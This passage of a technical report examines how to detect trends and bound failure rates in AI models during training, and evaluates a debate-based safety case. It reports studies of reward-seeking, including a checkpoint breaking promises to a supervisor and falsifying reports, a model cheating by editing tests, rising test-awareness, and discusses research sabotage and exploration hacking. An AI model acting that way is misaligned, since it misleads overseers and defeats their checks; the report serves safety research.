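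Detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes a lot of data. If the autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 between two separate windows of 30 checkpoints, the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. With 120 checkpoints in each window, it is about three times. Sampling error in the trait makes the rise even harder to detect. If a trait's true rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the developer estimates it from 1,000 outputs per checkpoint, sampling error adds nearly as much variance as the trait itself. A true autocorrelation of 0.8 then appears as about 0.42.

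A more basic problem is that the theory describes a stable equilibrium that gradually loses its stability as conditions change. The end of a transient is usually a different kind of event:

- Near a ghost attractor, the equilibrium has already gone. Any slowing down happened before the transient began.
- Near a saddle, the unstable direction was unstable from the start, and its growth rate doesn't change as the system leaves.
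- In a metastable state, noise eventually carries the system over a barrier. If the barrier's height is constant, the recovery rate is constant too, right up to the jump.

Slow–fast systems are a partial exception, because the slow part can act like a gradual change in conditions for the fast part. The growth of the hybrid strategy in the in-context learning experiments may have been such a change, though that alone doesn't guarantee a detectable signal.

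Training can also produce false signals. Smaller batches add noise, which raises the variance of a trait even when it is stable. Lowering the step size makes the weights bounce less, as described in "Checking whether a neural network has stopped changing", and could hide a real rise in variance. A generic indicator is therefore easiest to interpret while the batch size and step size are constant.

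Indicators based on a known mechanism are more promising. For example, the sharpness threshold gave early warning of loss spikes in Ghosh's small network, but there is no comparable threshold for when a language model will change strategy.

### Learning the dynamics from repeated runs

A single run usually passes through each state only once, so it is hard to separate the underlying tendency from chance. With repeated runs, we can collect all the moments at which some run had a trait level near x and measure how much the trait changed over the next interval of length Δ. The average change divided by Δ estimates the drift, f(x), and the variance of the changes divided by Δ estimates the strength of the noise.

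A graph of the drift can distinguish some cases that look identical in a single run. The system has a stable point where the drift crosses zero from positive to negative, and an unstable one where it crosses from negative to positive. Where the drift comes close to zero but never reaches it, the system has a ghost attractor.

The drift is hardest to measure where it is smallest. Suppose 20 runs reach a 10% rate of sycophancy, and over the next 100 steps the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The standard error is about 0.22 points, so the developer can't tell whether the rate has settled at 10% or is slowly moving away from it. Even with 100 runs, the same average would be only two standard errors from zero. Short branches from a few checkpoints can provide these repetitions with less compute than complete runs.

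The method also assumes that the trait level captures everything relevant about the state. If two models are equally sycophantic but one is about to change strategy, averaging them gives a drift that describes neither. In the experiments on in-context learning, the network's accuracy on its training task was the same before and after it switched strategies. A developer would need to track at least one more quantity, such as accuracy on the swapped labels.

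Carroll and colleagues compared whole trajectories instead. They recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of measurements varies most. One of the two main directions closely followed the difference between ridge regression and memorisation, even though the analysis used no information about either solution. They point out that the same technique could compare runs with different seeds, but warn that even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points in this kind of plot. They trusted the turning points in their own plots only because the loss on new rules turned at the same times.

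### Acting when a state may be transient

People who manage lakes, fisheries and invasive species face the same uncertainty, usually with only one ecosystem and no chance to repeat its history. Ecologists advise them to treat the present state's stability as a hypothesis, model the mechanisms that could end it, and compare possible actions under each explanation.

Suppose an invading plant is rare and a native plant is common. If the native community is stable, planting more natives can speed its recovery after a disturbance. If it is a saddle, the invader grows whenever it is rare, and adding natives may do little good. An invader that grows at a rate of 0.1 per month takes about 23 months to grow back after 90% of it is removed, so regular removal works under either explanation. If the native community is a ghost attractor, the manager has to change the underlying conditions, as in the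 plankton example.

By the same reasoning, how often a developer tests a model should depend on how quickly a behaviour spreads once it is common enough to detect, not on how long the model has been stable. In the earlier example of reward hacking, the softmax run that started at 0.01% took about 25,000 units of time to reach 50%, but it was above 1% for only the last 270 or so. A developer who tested every 1,000 units because nothing had happened for 20,000 would probably miss the whole transition.

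### Reward-seeking across checkpoints

The best-documented trend in a safety-relevant trait during a large reinforcement learning run comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from a run that trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training, to find out how far its behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a model that acts to satisfy the grader and one that acts on its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

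They therefore changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, according to which the grader rewards one coding style while users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model behaved, so the model couldn't simply imitate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account for OpenAI's research blog, define the grader gap as

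rate of style f when the grader wants f and users want the opposite − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite and users want f.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Including a second party matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model could adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users would like it too.

The researchers used three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. They fine-tuned 36 models for each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions. They tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

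On average across the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader opposed. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The trend towards the grader was clear and almost steady on two of the four main sets of tasks, but weaker on the other two, where it was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs of parties.

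The result was more worrying in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test about falsifying reports.

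The researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they had reason to know. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, its average grader gap for one of the styles was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had independently judged that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The researchers also trained models to please a particular party, and the method mostly identified the right one. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

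These checks make it likely that the trend in o3 is real, but they don't show how far it would continue or whether another run would repeat it. Højmark and colleagues estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had increased, for every pairing with the grader. That estimate accounts for the limited number of sampled outputs but not for differences between training runs, since there was only one run. Four checkpoints are also too few to tell whether the rise is levelling off or speeding up.

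In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The code, the documents and every test output are public. Olmo 3 may have had less reason than o3 to learn about its grader, or the invented documents may not have affected its behaviour strongly enough. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get their procedure working, caution that a null result on a new model could mean either. Running the same procedure on a version of Olmo deliberately trained to cheat would help to decide between them. If the gap grew in that version, the null result for the ordinary model would be much more convincing.

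A related trait did change in Olmo 3. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measures how often the model remarks that it is being tested, using checkpoints from every stage of training. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially during fine-tuning on worked examples, collapsed during preference tuning and rose again during reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the three extra weeks of reinforcement learning described at the start of this report roughly doubled the rate. A forecast based on the fine-tuning trend would have predicted a further rise during preference tuning, when the rate actually fell. Even a good trend therefore helps predict behaviour only within the stage it comes from.

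Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after release. They suggest that developers could treat a sudden rise in the grader gap as a warning that the grader is rewarding something they didn't intend. Such a rise would be an early-warning signal based on a mechanism, but nobody has yet shown that it appears before the cheating does.

### Forecasting reward and forecasting everything else

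Forecasts of the reward itself are much more successful. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and other researchers studied how reinforcement learning improves language models as the amount of compute grows, in experiments that used more than 400,000 processor-hours. For their recommended recipe, ScaleRL, they fitted a curve to the first part of a run and accurately predicted its performance up to 100,000 processor-hours. The curve is

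R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the initial pass rate on held-out problems, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model is halfway to the ceiling, and B controls how steep the curve is.

Early checkpoints may not be enough to forecast the ceiling. While C is much smaller than C_mid, the improvement is roughly (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, so a run with a high ceiling and a large C_mid can look almost the same as one with a lower ceiling and a smaller C_mid. Suppose two runs both start at 20% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and makes half of its total improvement by 20,000 processor-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and makes half of its improvement by 30,000. After 2,000 processor-hours, their pass rates differ by only about 0.1 percentage points. After 50,000 they differ by about 9 points, and after 100,000 by about 13.

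Reward is relatively easy to forecast because training pushes it in one direction, it has a maximum, and every batch measures it again. Traits that training doesn't reward lack these advantages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) describes an extreme example, in which a model that learns from automatically checked answers can drift into reasoning in strange or seemingly meaningless language. Koller proves that this kind of training places no limit on the drift, while fine-tuning on worked examples does. In experiments, drift arose specifically when the model was learning reasoning that the base model couldn't already produce. Even a perfect forecast of such a model's score wouldn't predict whether people could still read its reasoning.

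Some changes in unrewarded traits are predictable when the training data is fixed in advance. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels forecast how preference tuning would change the values that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model expresses. They used only the dataset and the model's internal activity on it, without training the model. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. This is good enough to identify which values are likely to move most, but it doesn't measure how accurately the method predicts the size of each change. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast this way because the model writes its own training examples, which change as it learns.

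The number of samples needed also differs greatly. With 1,000 independent answers, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If a model hacks once in 10,000 answers, a developer needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one hack, and about 250,000 to estimate the rate with a standard error of 20% of its value. Measuring a trend requires that many answers at each checkpoint. Measuring the trend in o3's coding style took 144 fine-tuned models and roughly 600,000 test outputs, even though the styles themselves were common.

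Sampling more outputs from the same run can't replace training more seeds. A few seeds may be enough to forecast reward if the runs follow similar curves, but runs can still split into groups that differ in an unrewarded trait. In the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues, for example, some seeds learned to copy wrong hints and others did not, so an average would not describe any of them. A developer needs around 25 runs to estimate the share of seeds that end up with such a trait to within about 10 percentage points.

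## Making safety claims that do not need convergence

Forecasting a trait from checkpoints can take dozens of runs, but some safety claims don't depend on a forecast. Suppose a developer stops a run at step 50,000 and announces that the model rarely gives dangerous answers. The claim could be about the model with its weights frozen at that step, the same model after another 5,000 steps of training, or a model produced by repeating the run with a new seed.

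A frozen model has a fixed probability of giving each output to each prompt, so its failure rate on a given mix of prompts is also fixed. We can estimate that rate by testing, even if the weights were changing rapidly when training stopped. Further training could change the rate, so a claim about the model after more training needs a limit on how much its behaviour can change. A claim about a repeated run needs an assumption about how much runs differ.

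Tests of one model are weak evidence about the training recipe behind it. In the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues, two of the three models trained with 75% accurate hints, each from a different seed, learned to copy almost every wrong hint. Even thorough, accurate tests of the third model would have been misleading about the recipe. Each training run is only one observation of the recipe, so a developer would have to train 59 models with independent seeds, and find none of them bad, to be 95% confident that the recipe produces a bad model less than 5% of the time.

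### Bounding the failure rate of a frozen model

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

A model with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. If the developer sees no failures, 0.1% is therefore an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. For n tests with no failures, the bound is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

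The calculation involves no training dynamics, but it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 prompts are variations on 30 templates, and the model always treats variations of a template alike, the developer has in effect run 30 tests and the bound is 9.5%. The grader must also recognise failures. If it misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test results weakens the bound too. A developer who runs 3,000 tests on each of 20 checkpoints and releases one with no failures has had 20 chances to get that result by luck. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the checkpoints corrects for this, but raises the bound to 0.2%. Running new tests on the chosen checkpoint would avoid the correction.

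The bound applies to the system as tested, including its instructions, tools and sampling settings. A developer who quantises the weights afterwards has to repeat the tests on the quantised model. Even with a valid bound of 0.1%, a model that answers a million prompts a day could fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

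### Carrying a test result over to an updated model

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that fine-tuning can quickly erode a model's safeguards, even when the people doing it mean no harm. A developer who knows how far the output distribution has moved can still use an old test result to bound the new failure rate. Suppose the KL divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.02 nats on the same mix of prompts. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one.

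Now sort the outputs into failures and everything else. Let p be the old failure rate and q the new one. Merging outputs into groups discards detail, which can never increase a KL divergence, so

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ 0.02.

With p at its upper bound of 0.001, the left side grows as q rises above p and equals the right side when q is about 1.24%, so the failure rate could have risen about twelvefold. The divergence alone gives no tighter limit, because an update that made every failure about 12 times as likely and every other output about 1% less likely would have exactly this divergence.

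Pinsker's inequality is simpler but cruder. The left side above is zero when q = p, and so is its slope. Its second derivative with respect to q is 1/[q(1 − q)], which is never less than 4. The left side is therefore at least 2(q − p)², which gives

q − p ≤ √(0.02/2) = 0.1.

This bound allows a rise of 10 percentage points. It is so loose here because the second derivative is close to 4 only for failure rates near one half, and is about 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

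| KL divergence of new model from old | Highest failure rate, exact bound | Highest failure rate, Pinsker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 22% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 71% |
| 6.9 nats | 100% | 100% |

Both bounds become useless for long outputs. The divergence for a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the new model's outputs. If the update adds 0.02 nats of divergence per token, the total reaches 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) after about 345 tokens, which is enough for a failure rate of 0.1% to rise to 100%.

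Many small updates can add up to a large change. Some reinforcement learning methods limit each updated model's divergence from the model just before it. If that limit is 0.0002 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of a behavior to rise by up to one percentage point per update. After 100 updates, the combined bound is 100 percentage points, which no longer limits that probability. The developer should therefore measure the current model's divergence from the tested checkpoint.

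A change in the prompts is worse, because no measurement on the old prompts covers it. If 5% of users start asking a kind of question the tests never included, and the model always fails on it, the failure rate rises to about 5.1% even though the weights haven't changed.

To estimate the divergence, the developer has to sample outputs from the new model and compute their probabilities under both models. If the samples are easy to grade, it makes more sense to grade them, since 3,000 clean ones would restore the 0.1% bound. The KL calculation is more useful when grading requires human experts, or when a developer wants to fix a limit before training starts. A strict guarantee must also account for sampling error in the estimated divergence.

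Capping the probability ratio gives a stronger result. If no output is more than twice as likely under the new model as under the old one, the failure rate can at most double, however long the outputs are. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) enforces such a cap when the model is used. The system draws outputs from the new model until it accepts one, and the probability of acceptance falls as an output's ratio rises above the cap. To choose the cap, the method starts from a very cautious value and raises it for as long as the estimated risk stays within the user's tolerance. It estimates the risk from graded data from the old model, reweighted to represent the new one.

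With exact weights, the expected risk is at most the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much replacing one graded example could change the chosen cap. This guarantee holds on average over prompts, and only if the mix of prompts stays stable. In an experiment on artificial sequences that mimic protein design, a 14-million-parameter language model without the cap soon broke the design constraints in more than 80% of its samples, while the method controlled that rate. Long text would be harder to handle because small changes in token probabilities compound. If each of an output's 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the whole output would be about 21,000 times as likely, and with a cap of 2 the system would accept it about once in 10,000 tries.

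### Regret bounds at a fixed horizon

When a learner plays repeatedly, theorists can bound its performance after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not play has settled. One example is a learner that uses multiplicative weights. It starts every action's weight at 1, plays each action in proportion to its weight, and multiplies each action's weight by exp(η × payoff) after each round.

Suppose there are N actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the total weight starts at ln N and ends no lower than η times the total payoff of the best single action. In each round, it rises by at most η times the learner's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Putting these together gives

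regret ≤ (ln N)/η + nη/8.

The best step size is η = √(8 ln N / n), which makes the regret at most √((n/2) ln N). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this result from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.024 and each of the two terms in the bound is about 29, so the total regret is at most 59, or 0.0059 per round. A simpler proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as large.

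This choice of step size requires knowing in advance when the run will stop. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that a gradually shrinking step size keeps the regret below √(n ln N) at every n. In the example, this bound is 0.0083 per round, so the guarantee is only a little weaker when the stopping point is unknown.

The learner must see what every action would have earned, but the opponents may do anything. Regret is measured against the best single action given the moves the opponents actually made, so a learner can have low regret and still earn little if no single action would have done well.

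### Average strategies and final policies

If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their time-averaged strategies are close to equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) state in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the total the players could gain by each deviating alone from these average strategies exactly equals the sum of their average regrets. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs the players actually received cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss, leaving only how well each could have done against the other's average strategy.

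When two players use the tuned rule for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, their average regrets add up to at most 0.012. Each player's average policy therefore puts between 48.8% and 51.2% probability on heads, but the final policies can be anywhere on a cycle that keeps drifting outward. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, actual play under a randomised version of the rule concentrates near pure strategies.

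The regret bound doesn't rule out poor play in the final rounds. A bound of 59 on total regret would allow a learner that had no regret before the last 58 rounds to lose a full point in each of them. A developer who wants the guarantee to apply in use therefore has to deploy the average policy, for example by saving the policy from every round and drawing one at random for each new game. Averaging the weights of neural networks isn't equivalent, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights.

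Some learning rules bring the final policy to equilibrium, but slowly or under restrictive conditions. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoff twice, converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, although Cai and colleagues report that this can take arbitrarily long. Their own method runs a learning rule in the background, and each player plays the running average of the strategies that rule produces. This works if payoffs are linear in the opponents' strategies, because each player can then work out from two consecutive rounds what it would have observed under that rule. The distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to (ln d)/T, where d is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best achievable rate is not fully understood, even for two-player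 zero-sum games.

Researchers have trained language models with self-play methods that treat alignment with human feedback as a zero-sum game. The theorems, however, cover strategies that give every action its own probability, and a language model doesn't adjust its outputs one by one. The formula depends on the number of possible outputs, N, only through its logarithm, so even with 50,000 possible tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, it gives an average regret of 0.23 after 10,000 rounds. But to achieve this, the learner would need to track a separate weight for each of the 50,000¹⁰⁰ outputs and see each one's payoff after every round.

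### Bounding the total payoff

Regret bounds can also limit how badly a whole group does. Welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, and OPT is the highest welfare that a central planner could achieve. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if there is some planned set of actions such that, whatever the players are currently doing, the payoffs they would get by switching one at a time to their planned actions add up to at least

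λ · OPT − μ · (current welfare).

A player's total payoff is at least what its planned action would have earned, minus its regret. Adding this up over players and rounds, and collecting the welfare terms on one side, gives

average welfare ≥ [λ · OPT − (sum of average regrets)] / (1 + μ).

*Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) uses this inequality and credits it to Tim Roughgarden. With ten players, two actions each, λ = μ = 1 and an OPT of 8, the average welfare after 10,000 rounds of tuned multiplicative weights is at least 3.97. In the limit it would be at least 4, so stopping early weakens the guarantee by less than 1%. According to *Learning in Games* (2016), the factor lost in auctions of several items is typically 1.58 or 2.

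Syrgkanis and colleagues found that learners do much better if they all give extra weight to recent payoffs. For two players with two actions each, their regrets then add up to less than 2.8 however long the game lasts, whereas the ordinary bound is 118 after 10,000 rounds. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds that, for a related family of learners, either play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium or the average welfare exceeds the smoothness bound.

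The welfare guarantee again covers the average over the run, and welfare counts only the players' payoffs, so two trading agents could achieve high welfare by jointly defrauding a customer who isn't a player. To apply the bound to language-model agents, a developer would also need to find λ and μ for a game whose actions nobody can list. Syrgkanis and colleagues tested their algorithms in a simulated auction with four bidders.

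### Keeping a run inside a safe region

If a run can't leave a safe region, the developer doesn't need to know where in the region it will end. The region above two thirds in the stag hunt has this property because of the payoffs. Control engineers often prove that a system has this property with a barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. If every update keeps h at or above, say, 90% of its previous value, h can never become negative.

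For example, suppose a developer wants to keep a model's rate of sycophantic answers below 5%, and the rate is now 2%. The distance to the limit, h, is 3 percentage points. The next update may raise the rate by at most 0.3 points, and this allowance shrinks as the rate approaches 5%.

To prove in advance that training will obey this rule, the developer must know the effect of an update from every point in the region. Alternatively, the developer can check each update and discard those that break the rule. This takes a lot of compute, because measuring a rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 20,000 outputs after every update.

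Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid the repeated tests by certifying a region of weight space before the update. They give each weight an interval and use interval arithmetic to compute the worst performance that any combination of weights in those intervals could produce on a set of examples. They search for the largest intervals for which this worst case still meets the required performance. During later training, the developer moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest edge. The guarantee holds whatever data and training algorithm the developer uses, so it needs no assumption about the dynamics. The most useful regions appeared early in the search, and they got better results by stopping it before it converged.

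The certificate depends on a sample, so it needs a margin for sampling error. With 3,000 held-out examples, the standard correction for 95% confidence is 2.2 percentage points. The intervals must also cover many combinations of weights that training would never reach, and the bounds they give get looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change.

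The researchers certified small image classifiers, but only the last layer of a larger network. For language models, they certified a single linear layer that classified hate speech or sentiment from the model's frozen internal representations. Certifying a whole language model that writes free text would be much harder. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It certifies a region around a policy that is safe on one task, then clips the weights back into that region while the policy learns another task.

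Other researchers have applied barrier functions to language models during text generation. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns the barrier from internal states labelled safe or unsafe, then steers the model's internal activity away from the unsafe side. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) uses a related technique from control theory. These methods constrain how a model generates one answer rather than how it changes during training, so they support claims about a frozen model. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the learned barrier, because steering will not prevent a dangerous state that the barrier classifies as safe.

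### Computing everything a run can reach

A developer who plans only a few more updates needs to show only that the model will be safe when those updates end. Finite-time reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach by a given step. If every state in the set is safe, the model will be safe at that step, even if further training would have made it unsafe.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0. Each update moves it a tenth of the way towards the average of the data, which the developer knows only to be between 0.9 and 1.1:

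new w = w − 0.1(w − d).

After ten updates, w must be between 0.586 and 0.716. This calculation uses only the update rule, the starting point and the range of the data, and doesn't assume an equilibrium.

Simple interval arithmetic gives a much wider interval because it treats the two copies of w in the formula as if they could take different values. After ten updates, the computed width is 0.32, while the true width is 0.13. After 100 updates, the computed width is about 2,800, although the true width never exceeds 0.2. An analysis can therefore be valid but too loose to be useful after enough steps, even when the run is stable.

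*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) applies reachability analysis to neural-network training. For each weight, it computes an interval containing every value the run could produce if an attacker changed a limited part of the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the approach to removing the influence of particular data and protecting privacy. For a large language model, the developer would have to propagate intervals through every layer at each of thousands of updates. No published certificate of this kind seems to cover a full training run of such a model.

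### Generalisation when the weights keep moving

A model generalises if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. One classical way to prove this is to show that training is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the finished model's loss on any input. This assumes that training converges to a finished model. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues) replaces the finished model's loss with the long-run average of the loss along the training path.

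They define the stability coefficient β as the largest change in that average, on any input, that could result from replacing one of the n training examples. If the loss is never more than L, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss on new data ≤ average loss on training data + β + 2(nβ + L) √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 50,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, a β of 1/50,000 means that the average loss on new data is at most 0.024 above the average on the training data. If β is 0.001, the bound allows a gap of 0.62, which guarantees very little.

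The theorem allows the weights to cycle or move chaotically forever, but it requires the average loss on each input to settle to the same value from almost any starting point. This is less demanding than it sounds, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, four runs of an image classifier followed quite different paths through weight space while their test accuracy settled to the same range. But a run that stops in the middle of a long transient doesn't satisfy the condition, because its averages haven't settled yet. Neither does a training recipe that produces different strategies from different seeds.

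The guarantee also covers the average loss over the training path, not the loss of the final model. If the average loss is 0.01, at most a tenth of the checkpoints can have a loss of 0.1 or more, so a checkpoint drawn at random has at most a 10% chance of being that bad. But the checkpoint that the developer releases could be one of them.

The main practical problem is that nobody can measure β, because it is a maximum over all possible training sets and inputs. Experiments try only some of these, so they give a lower bound when the theorem needs an upper one. Chandramoorthy and colleagues proved that β is smaller when the loss's dependence on its past values fades quickly, and suggested the autocorrelation of the test loss as a rough guide. They trained the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 50% of the labels corrupted. The estimated lower bound on β for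 VGG16 rose with the corruption. For ResNet18, ranking the corruption levels by autocorrelation gave the same order as ranking them by generalisation gap.

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) bounds the worst model on the attractor instead of the average, so its result would cover the final policy if the run had reached the attractor. The bound depends on what the paper calls the sharpness dimension, which is calculated from the rates at which one update stretches or shrinks small differences between weights. The dimension is the number of rates that can be added, from the largest down, before the total turns negative, plus a fraction for the next rate. If the rates are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, the first two add up to 0.1 and the third would take the total below zero, so the dimension is 2 plus 0.1/0.3, or about 2.3.

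The theorem requires that the loss be bounded and smooth and that a compact attractor exist. Its bound includes a hard-to-measure term for how much the attractor depends on the training data. Even without that term, the bound can be too loose to use. With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a resolution of 0.01 in weight space, the bound's main term is below 1 only if the dimension is less than about 680. The smaller of the two networks the researchers trained on handwritten digits had 12,960 weights.

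Tuci and colleagues therefore tested whether the dimension predicts which runs generalise better, rather than whether the bound itself is tight. It did fairly consistently, including for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, where sharpness alone was an unreliable predictor. Computing the dimension requires estimating the Hessian's whole spectrum, which the researchers acknowledge still takes a great deal of computation for much larger models.

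## Judging safety arguments about unfinished training

A safety argument usually combines several claims, and often only one or two of them require training to have converged. These claims can be hard to spot when a developer writes about incentives instead of equilibrium. For example, a developer might argue, "we reward honest answers, so the model will be honest". The reward indicates at most where training would lead if it ran long enough and tried every strategy that increases reward. The conclusion also requires training to have reached that point.

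A reader can find a step that assumes training reached equilibrium by replacing every mention of optimal play, best responses or incentives with "the policy at the stopping point" and checking whether the evidence still supports the claim. Test results from the released model still support it because they describe that policy. If the evidence is a proof that honesty earns the highest reward, the claim is no longer supported, because training may never have reached the policy that the proof describes.

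### The equilibrium step in a debate safety case

Debate is a proposed way to train models on questions that people can't easily judge. Two models argue about an answer, a human or simulated human judge decides which one is right, and training rewards the models accordingly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for a model trained this way. A safety case is a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose.

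The setting here is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Buhl and colleagues divide the case into four claims:

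1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher level, ε.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε.

At equilibrium, neither debater could gain more than a little by switching to any other policy, however different. The claim that equilibrium implies few mistakes is about the game, so theorists could in principle prove much of it without training a model. The claim about outcomes needs only an error rate, from any source. But developers would use debate precisely where they can't measure the error rate directly, so if training hasn't reached equilibrium, they have no value of ε to put into the claim about outcomes.

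Buhl and colleagues support the equilibrium claim in three stages. A proof would show that a suitable pair of models exists and that one debater doesn't need vastly more computation than the other. Diminishing returns from training and outputs that look roughly reasonable would suggest that the run had reached a local equilibrium. Further evidence would then have to show that this local equilibrium is close to a global one.

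A long transient could produce the same diminishing returns. In the softmax example from "Identifying a long transient and estimating how long it lasts", a policy that initially hacked 0.01% of the time received an almost constant reward for most of the run, even though a higher-reward strategy was available throughout.

The last stage has the least support. Equilibria of Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, are easy to compute when a table lists all the payoffs. Debate has no such table, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge significant uncertainty about whether gradient descent can find its equilibrium in a realistic time. A model may also have learned something from many examples that could take an enormous number of steps to set out as an argument.

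They do expect that enough training would generally bring the models close to equilibrium, because training rewards good play. That isn't enough in every game, since training also rewards good play in matching pennies, where the players' strategies cycle forever. Debate should avoid this problem if honesty is a debater's best policy whatever the other does. But if each correction by one debater makes possible a new kind of misleading argument by the other, the policies could keep changing while the average reward stays flat.

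### What the argument assumes about exploration

A model engages in exploration hacking if it avoids trying a well-rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Its reward would level off just as it would at equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models aren't missing substantial rewards. They say that nobody knows how to get a robust one and call this "a major gap". They suggest training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would add, or using the best of many answers from a trusted model to estimate what the debater should be able to find. They also suggest freezing one debater while continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't missing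 important strategies.

They also assume that exploration hacking is the main way training could miss the equilibrium. They call this mostly a hunch and offer no evidence for it. Gradient descent could instead get stuck at a poor solution, and they have no good evidence against that. A model could also miss a good strategy without deliberately avoiding it, because it almost never tries it. An exploration guarantee has to cover these ordinary failures as well as deliberate ones.

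### How much error the debate argument tolerates

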